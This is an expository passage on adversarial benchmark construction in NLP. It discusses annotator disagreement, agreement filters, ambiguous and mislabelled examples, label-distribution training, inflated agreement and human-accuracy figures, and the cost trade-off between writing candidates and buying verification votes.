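The vote on the lamppost example was unanimous, and so was the vote on a short story about a man called Greg, who gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing in a survey. The statement is that he gave some of it. The writer and both verifiers chose contradiction, while the model's label was entailment. In conversation, "some" usually suggests "not all", because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Linguists call this a scalar implicature. But speakers can cancel it without contradicting themselves ("some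 of it, in fact all of it"), and in logic, giving all of the information entails giving some of it. The model's answer is therefore defensible, even though Nie and colleagues count it as a confirmed failure.

A unanimous label can also go out of date. One example is the statement that the film *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. In 2019, the writer labeled it entailment, counting from the 1978 original and the 2004 remake, and both verifiers agreed. By the same reasoning, the statement is false in 2026.

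Even a strict agreement rule admits many contestable examples, because verifiers sometimes agree by chance. If 60% of careful readers would choose the writer's label and 40% would choose another, the first two verifiers will both confirm the writer's label 36% of the time, and at least four out of five will do so 34% of the time.

A linguist who examined 500 examples from each round flagged only 3 to 4% as ambiguous or debatable. The published tags for the melee weapons and Greg examples don't include this flag, so a competent reader could probably contest a larger share of the labels.

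### Remedies that keep a single label

Discarding disputed examples takes little work, since no one has to find out why the verifiers disagreed. It suits a test set when writers produce more candidates than the builder needs. But it removes sound examples that a verifier mislabeled, and it keeps examples whose labels are contestable even though the verifiers agreed on them.

**Buying more votes** helps if most careful readers agree. Suppose 90% of verifiers would choose the same label for a clear example, but only 60% would for an ambiguous one. If the builder requires four matching votes out of five, 92% of the clear examples and 34% of the ambiguous ones pass. Requiring eight out of ten keeps about as many of the clear ones (93%) but only 17% of the ambiguous ones. The extra votes help the builder recognise ambiguous examples but don't make them clearer. On most of ChaosNLI's examples,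 people still disagreed after 100 votes.

**Overruling the writer** keeps the example but produces less reliable labels. In the earlier worked example, two verifiers and a tie-breaker would overrule the writer on about 439 of the 475 mislabelled candidates, but also on 53 of the 950 correctly labelled ones. 13.5% of the new labels would be wrong, including those that replace one wrong label with another, compared with 1.5% of the confirmed labels.

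Adversarial examples are meant to mislead, so the writer may have noticed something that the verifiers missed. Overruling the writer is safer if the verifiers first read the writer's explanation and still disagree. Even then, the builder has to compare the new label with the model's answer, because the model may have been right.

**Adjudication** makes sense when the adjudicator has more expertise or information than the original voters, like the senior annotator whom Gundawar and colleagues used. In expert exams, the question's author can sometimes respond as well. The risk is that one person's reading of an ambiguous example becomes the official one.

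A majority of annotators can reject a label that the person who chose it still accepts. In the experiment by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, the average number of accepted labels per example was 1.5 when the annotators who had chosen the labels decided whether they stood, and 1.28 when the other annotators decided by majority. Much of the conflict concerned the neutral label. Of the 153 reasons for neutral that failed at least one of these two checks, the other annotators rejected 92 that the annotator who wrote them still accepted. Those writers had read everyone's arguments, so simple inattention is an unlikely explanation.

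### Changing the wording or the set of labels

Some ambiguous examples are easy to repair. Changing the statement to "He gave some, but not all, of the information" would make it contradict the story about Greg on any reading. Adding "in 2019" would fix the statement about *Toolbox Murders*. An instruction to assume that both sentences describe the same scene would settle the race car example and many others.

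A reworded example is a new candidate, so the builder has to run the model on it again and ask new verifiers. The ambiguity may have been the only reason the model answered differently from the writer, and if the model gets the clearer version right, the original wasn't good evidence of a failure. Changing the guidelines can also change the correct labels of examples that nobody disputed, so applying the new rule only to the split votes would leave the benchmark with two labeling standards.

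The builder can also add a label for examples that the existing ones don't fit. *DynaSent*'s training data show how much difference "mixed sentiment" made:

| Source of sentences | Total | Majority chose "mixed" | No majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online reviews | 94,459 | 3,900 (4%) | 10,071 (11%) |
| Written to fool the model | 18,535 | 3,334 (18%) | 2,136 (12%) |

The adversarial set had a much larger share of mixed sentences but about the same share with no majority, so verifiers could usually agree on how to label them. Without the "mixed" label, verifiers would probably have split many of those votes between positive, negative and neutral, and the sentences would have looked ambiguous.

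Potts and colleagues also had workers relabel an older sentiment dataset that had no mixed category. Of the roughly 230 sentences originally labeled neutral, only 44 got a neutral majority. Another 39 got a mixed majority, 25 had no majority, and the rest got a positive or negative majority. Leaving out a category can therefore make the other labels less accurate, because annotators use the middle label for whatever doesn't fit.

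A new label works best if it describes the text. Chen and colleagues use "ambiguous" when it is unclear whether two texts refer to the same thing and different assumptions would lead to different labels. For example, a sentence about when "he" directed his first film is ambiguous evidence about a named director. Three of the researchers labelled 102 claims separately and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83. They had designed the categories, so crowd workers would probably agree less.

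A general "disagreement" label describes the annotators rather than the example. Nighojkar and colleagues trained five language models with several sets of four labels. The models did worst when the fourth label covered every example with low agreement, and better when it split just one of the usual labels into high-agreement and low-agreement cases. This result is a reason not to group hug positions, unclear pronouns and careless votes under one label, although a category that models learn easily isn't necessarily valid.

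Finally, a builder can leave disputed examples out of the main score and publish them as a separate set, so that people can study ambiguity without affecting the benchmark's ranking. ChaosNLI came from such examples. But a set like this probably needs cleaning. Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew 500 examples from ChaosNLI, and their four annotators gave more than a third of them at least one wrong label. ChaosNLI's original votes probably contain similar mistakes, and a model that fails to predict those mistakes may still have understood the examples.

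### Is disagreement noise or information?

These remedies reflect a dispute about what a gold label represents. Some researchers want one rule, applied consistently. Weber-Genzel and colleagues cite Samuel Bowman and George Dahl, who argued in 2021 for consistently labelled benchmarks. Without a common rule, annotators may judge some examples more strictly than others, and a model's score then depends partly on whether its answers happen to match the standard used for each example.

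Other researchers treat variation among annotators as part of the truth about an example. In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski had 50 crowd workers relabel each of nearly 500 inference examples and concluded that noise could not explain the disagreements. On this view, if 62% of people choose entailment, 25% neutral and 13% contradiction, a model should learn those shares. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) contrasts this target with methods like Dawid and Skene's, which use the votes to estimate a single hidden label.

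Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tests whether the votes contain information. If disagreement were pure noise, training a model to be slightly unsure about every example should work about as well as training it on the real votes. Kohli trained models both ways on ChaosNLI and measured how closely their uncertainty tracked disagreement among annotators. The correlation was 0.64 for models trained on the real votes, but between 0.45 and 0.49 for those trained with uniform uncertainty, which was no better than training on majority labels. Models trained on the votes of 80 annotators also did better at predicting where another 20 would disagree.

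Although disagreement is predictable, some of it may come from mistakes. People slip more often on long sentences and double negatives, and a model could learn to predict these mistakes. Kohli's experiment can't separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement because it uses the votes as they are. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed errors, agreement rose substantially, but much of the variation remained.

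Weber-Genzel and colleagues think a builder can remove errors and still keep every label that has a valid reason. The builder then has to decide whether the task should have a single label. One test is to write down a rule, explain it to the dissenters and ask them to label the example again. If they now agree, a single label is appropriate, as it should be for a school arithmetic problem. A rule could also make people agree on whether a joke is offensive, but the benchmark would then measure compliance with that rule, and the builder should say so.

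When verifiers disagree about harm, the dissenters may also share a race or gender. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, analysed four datasets on toxic language, hate speech and chatbot safety, and found that annotators' race and gender help explain their disagreements. A majority vote can therefore systematically remove one group's judgement. They also warn against pooling votes from different comments, because if men object to one comment and women to another, the two groups' combined votes can look the same.

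### How many annotators a label distribution requires

If the builder only wants to know which label most people would choose, a few votes usually suffice. Estimating how many people would choose it takes far more. Suppose 80% of all potential annotators would choose one label and 20% another:

| Votes | Chance of the wrong majority | Typical error in the estimated share | Chance that nobody chooses the minority label |
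| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10% | 23 points | 51% |
| 5 | 6% | 18 points | 33% |
| 9 | 2% | 13 points | 13% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 8 points | 0.4% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 4 points | Practically zero |

The majority label is safe as long as the sample's error isn't large enough to push 80% below half, and the chance of that falls very quickly as votes accumulate. The error in the share itself is

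$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true share and $n$ the number of votes. It shrinks only with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many annotators. With five votes, the builder will usually have the right majority, but can hardly tell an example that divides people 80 to 20 from one that divides them 60 to 40.

Kohli measured how many annotators are enough for training by giving models distributions made from random subsets of ChaosNLI's 100 votes. One measure was the distance between the model's probabilities and the human shares, called the KL divergence:

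$$\sum_k h_k \log \frac{h_k}{p_k}$$

Here $h_k$ is the share of people who chose label $k$, and $p_k$ is the model's probability for it. The other measure was the correlation described above between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement. Using all 100 votes instead of the majority label improved the results, and the table shows how much of that improvement each smaller number of votes achieved.

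| Annotators per example | Distance from the human shares | Correlation with human disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

About ten annotators are enough for the first purpose, and 20 to 50 for the second, measuring disagreement. The first measure depends mostly on the share of the most popular label, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Disagreement also depends on the smaller shares. For example, an 80/20/0 split and an 80/10/10 split can both produce four votes to one in a sample of five, although opinions are more divided in the latter. Kohli found the same difference between the two measures in a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, and cautions that the exact numbers may not apply to other tasks.

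These vote counts are probably too low for a test set. Kohli's models learned from 2,179 examples, so errors in individual distributions could partly cancel out, and Kohli always tested the models against all 100 votes. When a builder scores a model on one test example, no other examples can offset the error in that example's distribution. The level of disagreement calculated from ten votes correlated at only 0.74 with the level calculated from 100, and with 20 votes the correlation was 0.85.

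For a different purpose, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos arrive at a similar number: at most 20 annotators per comment are enough to estimate reasonably well whether annotators' group membership explains a divided vote. Three to five are too few because the measure of division they use needs at least three people in each group, and splitting five people into two groups leaves at most two in the smaller one. Adding people beyond 20 helped little, and the estimates remained somewhat unreliable however many were used. Few datasets have that many annotators per comment, so the evidence comes mainly from conversations with chatbots.

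Collecting more votes helps little if the builder publishes only their average. For Uncertain NLI, a 2020 dataset, people rated how likely a statement was on a sliding scale. Each example got two ratings, or three if the first two were far apart, but the dataset reports only the mean. As Nighojkar and colleagues point out, a score near 0.5 could mean that the raters were unsure or that they held opposite views.

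The scale may still be useful. Nighojkar and colleagues criticise the scores given to two statements, each of which four earlier annotators had labelled neutral and a fifth had labelled a contradiction. The claim that a singer on stage is on *American Idol* scored 0.01, and the claim that a boy in a paddling pool is cooling off in summer scored 0.89. Both scores seem sensible, and the label "neutral" hides the difference between them. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) also uses a sliding scale, but collects 25 to 30 ratings for each of its 210 examples and gives annotators a guide to what the numbers mean.

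For an adversarial benchmark, the most useful part of the distribution is the share of people who agree with the model. A builder might decide that a model has failed only if fewer than 10% of careful readers would give its answer. If none of 29 verifiers gives it, the builder can be about 95% confident that the share is below 10%. If none of five gives it, the builder can be equally confident only that the share is below 45%. The two verifiers' rejections of the model's reading of "some" are therefore very weak evidence of how many other people would accept it.

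## Checking what the agreement filter removed

Searching for model failures increases the number of ambiguous examples collected, and the acceptance rule then removes many of them. These effects may not cancel out, so the finished benchmark may contain more or fewer ambiguous examples than ordinary data.

Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, explain both effects in terms of a model's loss, the usual measure of how badly it predicts people's answers. If a share $h_k$ of people choose label $k$ and the model gives that label probability $p_k$, the average loss on an example has two parts:

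$$-\sum_k h_k \log p_k \;=\; -\sum_k h_k \log h_k \;+\; \sum_k h_k \log \frac{h_k}{p_k}$$

The first part on the right is the entropy of people's answers, which depends only on how much people disagree. The second is the KL divergence from the previous section, which is the model's own error. Three invented examples show why the difference matters:

| People's answers | Model's probabilities | Loss | From disagreement | From the model |
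| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All choose entailment | 70% entailment, 30% neutral | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Half entailment, half neutral | 50% each | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half entailment, half neutral | 99% entailment, 1% neutral | 2.31 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

A search for high loss ranks the second example above the first, even though the model perfectly predicts how people answer the second. Requiring verifiers to agree roughly corrects for this, because it tends to keep examples with low entropy. But it also removes most examples like the third, where the model is nearly certain about a question that divides people evenly. At least four out of five verifiers would confirm the writer's label on such an example only 19% of the time.

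### Searching for failures without human writers

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the first effect with AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy examples from an existing dataset. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on a partly trained model's internal representations of the examples, using random subsets of the training data. It removes the examples that more than a set share of the classifiers get right, then repeats until few are left to remove. Phang and colleagues ran it with 18 models on two inference datasets and two sets of commonsense questions.

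On MultiNLI, one of the inference datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The original annotators also agreed less on the remaining examples, and agreement fell almost steadily as the filtering model got stronger. The examples that AFLite removed in its first pass had high agreement whichever model it used.

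At least three of five annotators had agreed on each of these examples, so a majority rule doesn't prevent the problem. It sets a minimum level of agreement, and a later search for failures collects examples close to that minimum. The same could happen if someone filters a finished benchmark to keep only the questions that current models still get wrong.

Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the disputed examples were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. After the strongest filtering, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on both inference datasets, so a few contested labels could change their ranking. The rankings varied with the model used for filtering. For disputed examples, the team suggests collecting more labels and scoring models against the label distribution.

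### Training on adversarial examples alone

Li and Michael wanted to know whether adversarial collection, including its agreement filter, leaves models with too little experience of ambiguity. They trained the same language model, RoBERTa-Large, on three sets of inference data:

| Training data | Number of examples |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary (the corpus by Bowman and colleagues, plus MultiNLI) | 942,854 |
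| Adversarial (*Adversarial NLI*) | 162,865 |
| Both | 1,105,719 |

They tested all three models on 3,113 ChaosNLI examples, each with 100 labels. The models had similar accuracy to each other at every level of human agreement, whether their answers were compared with a randomly chosen annotator's label or with the most common label. On the most divisive examples, all three were close to chance, so one could not have done much worse than the others.

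Li and Michael compared the models' confidence using perplexity, which for three labels ranges from 1, when a model puts all its probability on one label, to 3, when it splits its probability equally among them. The model trained only on adversarial data had a perplexity close to 1 on many more examples than the other two. Its perplexity also rose less as people disagreed more, and its probabilities were much further from the shares of people who chose each label, especially on ambiguous examples. The model trained on both kinds of data behaved much like the one trained on ordinary data, although all three were overconfident to some extent.

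Li and Michael suspect that the agreement filter caused the problem by removing ambiguous examples, but they also consider a general shift between datasets. The test examples came from the same two sources as the ordinary training data, so the adversarial-only model was working on unfamiliar material. This would also explain why adding ordinary data removed the effect. But they point out that unfamiliar material should have lowered accuracy too. Ordinary examples made up 85% of the combined training data, and the experiment doesn't show how few would have been enough to remove the effect. Alternatively, writers may have chosen clear-cut examples from the start because they wanted to be sure that the model's answer was wrong.

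The filter may be less to blame than Li and Michael suggest, because it excluded only the training examples on which no two verifiers agreed. The experiment is therefore better evidence against training only on adversarial data than about agreement filters. Training one model on all submissions and another on only the confirmed ones would test the filter more directly.

The development and test sets did go through the full filter, so a model that is overconfident about ambiguous examples will lose few points on those sets. Builders who care about this weakness need a separate test such as ChaosNLI.

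### Rereading the examples that passed

Some ambiguous examples pass the filter. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2022) provides detailed tags for all 3,200 development examples in *Adversarial NLI*. One annotator with ten years' training in linguistics spent several hundred hours on them. The tags included "ambiguous" when more than one label seemed appropriate, "error" when the gold label seemed wrong, and "debatable" when the example depended on a contestable judgement of what is plausible.

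| Round | Ambiguous | Error | Debatable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 2.2% | 10.8% |
| All | 5.0% | 2.6% | 7.0% |

In one debatable example, the passage describes *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* as a comic science fiction film, and the statement is that the film is humorous. The gold label is neutral, presumably because a comedy can fail to be funny, but the model chose entailment.

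One example tagged as an error concerns Albert Levitt, a judge who died in June 1968 according to the passage but in the summer of 1978 according to the statement. The gold label is neutral, but the model's answer, contradiction, is clearly right. Two verifiers must have confirmed the writer's mistake, perhaps because the date comes in brackets at the end of a statement about his career.

The share of ambiguous examples nearly tripled between the first and third rounds, as the models improved. This is consistent with writers relying more on contestable examples when they face a better model. But the third round also added passages from fiction, news and other kinds of text, which Williams and colleagues think partly explains the similar rise in debatable examples.

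The error rates help narrow the earlier estimates for the third round, which ranged from 3.5% to 11% wrong labels, depending on how often verifiers repeated the writer's mistakes. The linguist found 2.2% wrong labels, which makes 11% look unlikely, at least for plain errors. Adding the ambiguous examples brings the total to as much as 9.8%.

The linguist's figures may be too low, because the linguist knew each example's gold label and tagged the reasoning that leads to it. A second linguist retagged 300 of the examples, and the two agreed 91% of the time on the narrower tags. For a rare tag, that isn't much better than chance, since two people who each gave the tag to a random 5% of examples would agree on 90.5% of them.

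### How filtering inflates agreement and human accuracy

Builders often report agreement only for the examples they kept, even though they chose those examples for their agreement. Under a four-out-of-five rule, the most divided example that can pass has one dissenter, so 60% of its pairs of votes match. If every example in the benchmark were like this and the three labels were equally common, kappa would be

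$$\kappa_{\min} = \frac{0.6 - \tfrac{1}{3}}{1 - \tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.4$$

The rule therefore guarantees a kappa of at least 0.4 on the examples it keeps, however careless the verifiers are. Suppose five verifiers pick labels at random. Their kappa on all examples would be about 0, but at least four of them would agree on 14% of the examples, and their kappa on those alone would be 0.45.

*DynaSent*'s kappas of about 0.62 and 0.67 under this rule are therefore only 37% and 45% of the way from the minimum to full agreement. With two confirmations and a tie-breaker, as in *Adversarial NLI*, the minimum kappa is 0 if it is calculated from the writer's label and the first two verifiers' votes.

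Filtering can also turn an unsatisfactory agreement figure into an acceptable one. In *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), nine people assessed 253 subject lines written by language models for a mental-health application. Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.667, the minimum the researchers required for drawing conclusions. They then removed every subject line on which fewer than six of the nine assessors agreed, which left 137 and raised alpha to 0.70. The models' ranking stayed the same, which is reassuring, but the new alpha doesn't show that people can apply the rating scale reliably to subject lines in general.

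Human accuracy, which builders report for comparison with models, rises for the same reason. Suppose all candidates have correct labels, and verifiers label the easy half correctly 95% of the time and the hard half only 65% of the time. The builder keeps examples on which four out of five verifiers confirm the label.

| Examples | Votes used to measure accuracy | Human accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
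| All candidates | Any | 80% |
| Accepted examples | Votes from new verifiers | 86% |
| Accepted examples | The votes that decided acceptance | 93% |

The rule accepts 98% of the easy examples and 43% of the hard ones, so hard examples make up only 30% of the benchmark. This raises human accuracy to 86%. Measuring human accuracy with the same votes that decided acceptance adds another seven points, because those votes include the verifiers' lucky answers on accepted examples but not their mistakes on rejected ones. The builder also selected examples that the target model got wrong, which lowers the model's accuracy. Both effects make the measured gap between people and that model too large.

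Using new votes to measure human accuracy removes part of the bias. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) compared ways of collecting difficult reading questions and measured human accuracy with six annotations that were not used to set the gold answer. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.67 and 0.71 in the two sets where people did worse, compared with 0.81 and 0.77 in the other two. The paper then focused on questions where at least four out of five annotators agreed, which made up more than 80% of each of the harder sets. This probably removed some ambiguous questions, but it also left a set that was easier for people.

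Other practices can understate human accuracy. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the human scores in two popular groups of language tests. For one test, people answered only 100 questions, 3% of the test set, while models answered the whole set. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. To calculate human scores, some benchmarks took a majority vote, while others averaged individual scores or compared one person's answers with other people's.

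Declerck and colleagues also found wrong gold labels. The gold answer to one question, whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, is "true", although the passage calls it a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. A careful person is marked wrong on such a question, and an agreement filter would probably remove it. A human score is therefore hard to interpret unless the builder explains which questions people answered and how it combined their votes.

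### Losing the hardest valid examples

A writer may know more than the verifiers, or may have spent twenty minutes on an example that they read in one. If so, many verifiers will reject a correct label. The chance that the example passes depends on the share of verifiers who would get it right:

| Verifiers who would choose the correct label | One of three | Two plus a tie-breaker | Four of five |
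| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 99.9% | 97% | 92% |
| 70% | 97% | 78% | 53% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% | 19% |
| 30% | 66% | 22% | 3% |

If only 30% of verifiers can solve an example, a four-out-of-five rule will almost always remove it, even if it is sound. A rule that lets verifiers overrule the writer can do more damage. If the other 70% all make the same mistake, two verifiers and a tie-breaker would replace the correct label with the wrong one 78% of the time.

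The votes alone don't distinguish these examples from ambiguous ones, so a benchmark meant to test ability beyond that of ordinary readers can't rely on their agreement. Under a strict agreement rule, the benchmark will mostly contain examples that ordinary readers find easy and the target model finds hard. These expose the model's odd weaknesses but are of little use for measuring how it handles difficult problems.

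### Checks that builders can run

The most direct check is to have better-informed people relabel a random sample of the rejected examples. They should see the writer's explanation for each example. The sample should be mixed with some accepted examples, without showing which are which, so that the checkers don't assume every example is faulty. For each one, they decide whether the writer's label is wrong, clearly right, or one of several defensible labels.

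Even a good rule rejects some valid examples, so the builder needs to know what share of rejected examples to expect to be valid. In the earlier case with a 90% accurate model and 80% accurate verifiers, two verifiers and a tie-breaker would reject about 462 mislabelled candidates and 99 correctly labelled ones. About 18% of the rejected examples would therefore be valid ones rejected because verifiers made ordinary slips. Under the four-out-of-five rule, the share would be 34%. If the checkers found that 40% of the examples rejected by the tie-breaker rule were valid, the rule would probably be rejecting valid hard examples too. Checking a sample of 200 rejected examples would estimate the share to within about seven percentage points.

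Builders can also compare the collection before and after filtering. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a set of 8,800 questions about responsibility and blame, from which the researchers removed 1,161 because two experts chose different labels. They compared question types and label frequencies before and after, and found that the overall composition stayed similar but the label frequencies changed. In an inference benchmark, the neutral label deserves particular attention because many disputes involve it.

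Verifiers can also rate how sure they are of each answer, which gives a measure of difficulty besides their votes. *PADMÉ* (2026), a dataset for testing automatic evaluators of AI agents, used language models to filter 150 pairs of examples. Three people had rated their certainty about each pair from 0 (a guess) to 2 (certain). The average rating was 1.49 before filtering and 1.51 after two rounds, although agreement on the labels rose. By this measure, the filter didn't favour easy pairs. Filtering by the annotators' own votes might well have favoured them, because the annotators agreed much more on pairs about which all three felt certain.

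Agreement and human accuracy are easier to interpret if the builder reports them for a random sample of all candidates as well as for the final benchmark. Declerck and colleagues recommend releasing individual annotations so others can recalculate human scores by other methods. For an adversarial benchmark, the release should include the rejected examples and their votes. Other researchers could then apply a stricter or more lenient agreement rule and see whether the results change.

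Few papers give this much detail. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract information about 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. For the 1,901 tasks in papers from 2022 to 2025, their counts give the following shares:

| Detail | Share of tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Number of annotators per item | 63% |
| At least one measure of agreement | 42% |
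| A method for settling disagreements | 24% |
| Filtering or quality control after annotation | 24% |
| Disagreement kept as a label distribution | 0.6% |

The survey covers all kinds of annotation, not just benchmark building. Some tasks had only one annotator, so they had no disagreement to report. Papers that create datasets usually give more detail than papers that evaluate a model's output. The language model's answers matched a carefully checked sample about 80% of the time.

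The figure for filtering is particularly uncertain because two people reading the same papers agreed only 66% of the time on whether a paper reported any filtering, with an alpha of 0.19. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that such disagreements arose mainly where papers were incomplete or ambiguous. None of their 26 categories records whether a paper calculated agreement before or after filtering, so their data don't show how many published agreement figures come from filtered examples.

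## Dividing the budget between writing and checking

A benchmark builder can spend money on writers, who produce more candidates, or on verifiers, who show which candidates are worth keeping. These are easiest to compare by cost per accepted example, because the builder also pays for rejected candidates.

### The cost of one accepted example

Let $W$ be the writing cost per candidate, $V$ the price of one vote, $n$ the average number of votes per candidate and $r$ the share of candidates that pass. Then

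$$\text{cost per accepted example} = \frac{W + nV}{r}$$

Suppose a candidate costs $1.00 to write and a vote costs $0.10. As in the earlier worked example, one candidate in three has a wrong label and verifiers are 80% accurate. If two verifiers vote and both must confirm the label, 64% of the correct labels and 1% of the wrong ones pass, so 43% of all candidates are accepted. Each accepted example costs $1.20 / 0.43 = $2.79.

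The table repeats this for other rules and for more expensive votes. The builder orders all the votes at once, except under the tie-breaker rule, where the builder buys a third vote only if the first two verifiers choose different labels, which happens 34% of the time.

| Rule | Candidates accepted | Wrong labels left | Cost with $0.10 votes | With $0.50 votes | With $1.00 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
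| One of one | 57% | 5.9% | $1.94 | $2.65 | $3.53 |
| Two plus a tie-breaker | 61% | 1.5% | $2.03 | $3.58 | $5.51 |
| Three of five | 63% | 0.45% | $2.38 | $5.55 | $9.51 |
| Two of two | 43% | 0.8% | $2.79 | $4.65 | $6.98 |
| Four of five | 49% | 0.03% | $3.05 | $7.12 | $12.20 |

When each vote costs ten cents, requiring three of five verifiers to confirm a label is cheaper overall than requiring two of two, and leaves a smaller share of wrong labels. The votes cost 30 cents more per candidate, but two of two rejects more than a third of the correct examples, each of which cost a dollar to write.

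Three of five is cheaper than two of two until a vote costs about 23% as much as writing a candidate. Above that point, two of two is cheaper. The tie-breaker rule is cheaper than two of two whatever a vote costs, because each additional example it accepts takes about 1.9 extra votes and no extra writing.

The builder can also calculate the cost of keeping out each additional wrong label. Per 1,000 accepted examples, moving from the tie-breaker to three of five costs about $340 more and keeps out 11 wrong labels, or about $32 each. Moving from three of five to four of five costs another $670 and keeps out only 4 more, at about $160 each. If the builder collects votes one at a time and stops when the outcome is settled, three of five costs $2.14 per accepted example and the tie-breaker costs $2.02, so moving from the tie-breaker to three of five costs only about $11 per wrong label kept out.

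A stronger target model raises all these costs. Suppose each writing attempt costs the same but the model is right 98% of the time instead of 90%. A smaller share of attempts then produces a candidate, so each candidate costs $2.08 to write, and more of the candidates are mislabelled. Under the tie-breaker rule, an accepted example now costs $8.61, more than four times as much, and 7.5% of accepted labels are wrong. The three-of-five rule costs $9.65 per accepted example and leaves 2.3% of labels wrong, or about $20 extra for each wrong label kept out. Extra votes are therefore better value against the stronger model than against the weaker one, where the same step cost $32 per wrong label.

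If writers receive a bonus only for confirmed examples, the builder should add the bonus after dividing by $r$, because rejected candidates don't earn it.

### What builders have paid

Bartolo and colleagues spent about $27,000, or 75 cents per question, to train workers and to write and validate 36,000 questions. They paid $2.00 for a task in which a writer composed up to five questions that beat the model. If every task produced five, the writers' pay was 40 cents per question, or about $14,400. The rest must have covered training, validation, discarded work and any platform fees.

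These prices are from around 2020, for questions that fooled much weaker models than today's. Working time is easier to compare across years. The table below prices it at $20 an hour, the rate *MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses to compare the labelling costs of several benchmarks. The first row assumes five questions per task and doesn't allow for later rejections. The other rows give times per validated example.

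| Collection | Average time per example | Value at $20 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bartolo and colleagues, weakest to strongest model | 110, 144 and 137 seconds | $0.61, $0.80 and $0.76 |
| *Adversarial NLI*, round 1 | 199 seconds | $1.11 |
| *Adversarial NLI*, round 2 | 355 seconds | $1.97 |
| *Adversarial NLI*, round 3 | 284 seconds | $1.58 |
| AdVQA | 226 seconds | $1.26 |
| *Models in the Loop*, adversarial writing | 4,863 seconds | $27 |
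| *Models in the Loop*, ordinary writing | 11,537 seconds | $64 |

The time spent per example varies more than the averages show. Half of the examples in the second round of *Adversarial NLI* took 189 seconds or less, but some took far longer. The average probably fell in the third round because of the new kinds of text, since it was still 337 seconds on Wikipedia passages alone. Nie and colleagues also raised the pay as the rounds got harder, so the cost per example rose faster than the times suggest.

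The 81 minutes for adversarial writing in *Models in the Loop* have a different cause: writing a question took a median of about a minute, but only 1.86% of the questions were validated failures. The writers faced a stronger model and could submit questions that it answered correctly. The paper calls the 81 minutes a median, but dividing the median time per question by 1.86% gives only about 55 minutes. It may have used the mean time per question, which a few slow writers could have raised. The ordinary writers, who had no model to test their questions on, worked slightly faster, but only 0.63% of their questions were validated failures, so each validated failure took them over three hours.

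Checking was expensive here too. Every question got three validations, even if the model had answered it correctly, so each confirmed failure took about 161 validations, or $16 at ten cents each. A builder who only wants a test set of model failures can avoid most of this cost by sending verifiers only the questions the model seemed to get wrong. The validators often disagreed, so the figures for time per true failure are less certain than they look.

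The same experiment tested a way to speed up writing. A language model suggested questions that the target model had answered wrongly, and writers could accept, edit or reject them. With these suggestions, a validated failure took about 29 minutes. But a model trained on the resulting questions scored only 20.0 on Bartolo and colleagues' hardest test set, compared with 26.9 for a model trained on adversarial questions written without assistance. Failures found with a model's suggestions may therefore be less varied or less instructive than those people find on their own.

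Verification can cost nearly as much as writing, even when the model is easy to fool. Sheng and colleagues collected ten answers for each validated AdVQA question. At ten cents each, those answers would cost $1.00, compared with $1.26 for the time it took to write the question.

Recent expert labelling is even more expensive. Ma and colleagues estimate costs for several benchmarks made of traces, records of what AI agents did during a task. Checking traces involves similarly careful reading, though they aren't adversarially written. For TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark, one person spent an average of 35 minutes annotating each trace, and four more spent 20 minutes each verifying it. At $20 an hour, that is about $38 per trace, 70% of it for verification. For Who&When, another 2025 benchmark, three experts labelled each trace separately, discussed the doubtful ones and cross-checked the results. Together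 they spent 84.3 hours on 184 traces, which is 27.5 minutes or about $9 per trace. The real costs were probably higher, because $20 an hour is low for experts.

Checking a TRAIL trace takes 57% as long as the original annotation. This is well above 23%, the point at which requiring two of two verifiers to agree starts to use less of the budget than requiring three of five. At 57%, a builder with candidates like those in the worked example would have good reason to ask for a second opinion before a third, rather than order five at once.

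### More items or more votes per item

More items reduce sampling error, the part of a score that depends on which questions happened to be in the test. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $N$ items, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At 90% accuracy, the standard error of a benchmark score is 0.95 percentage points with 1,000 items and half that with 4,000. Many benchmarks are too small to identify the best model. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 public leaderboards and found that several models shared the leading tier on 12 of them. On Tau2 Airline, which has 50 tasks, 5 of 7 models shared it, and the leader's score fell by 3.07 points after adjusting for the luck that usually helps a model finish first.

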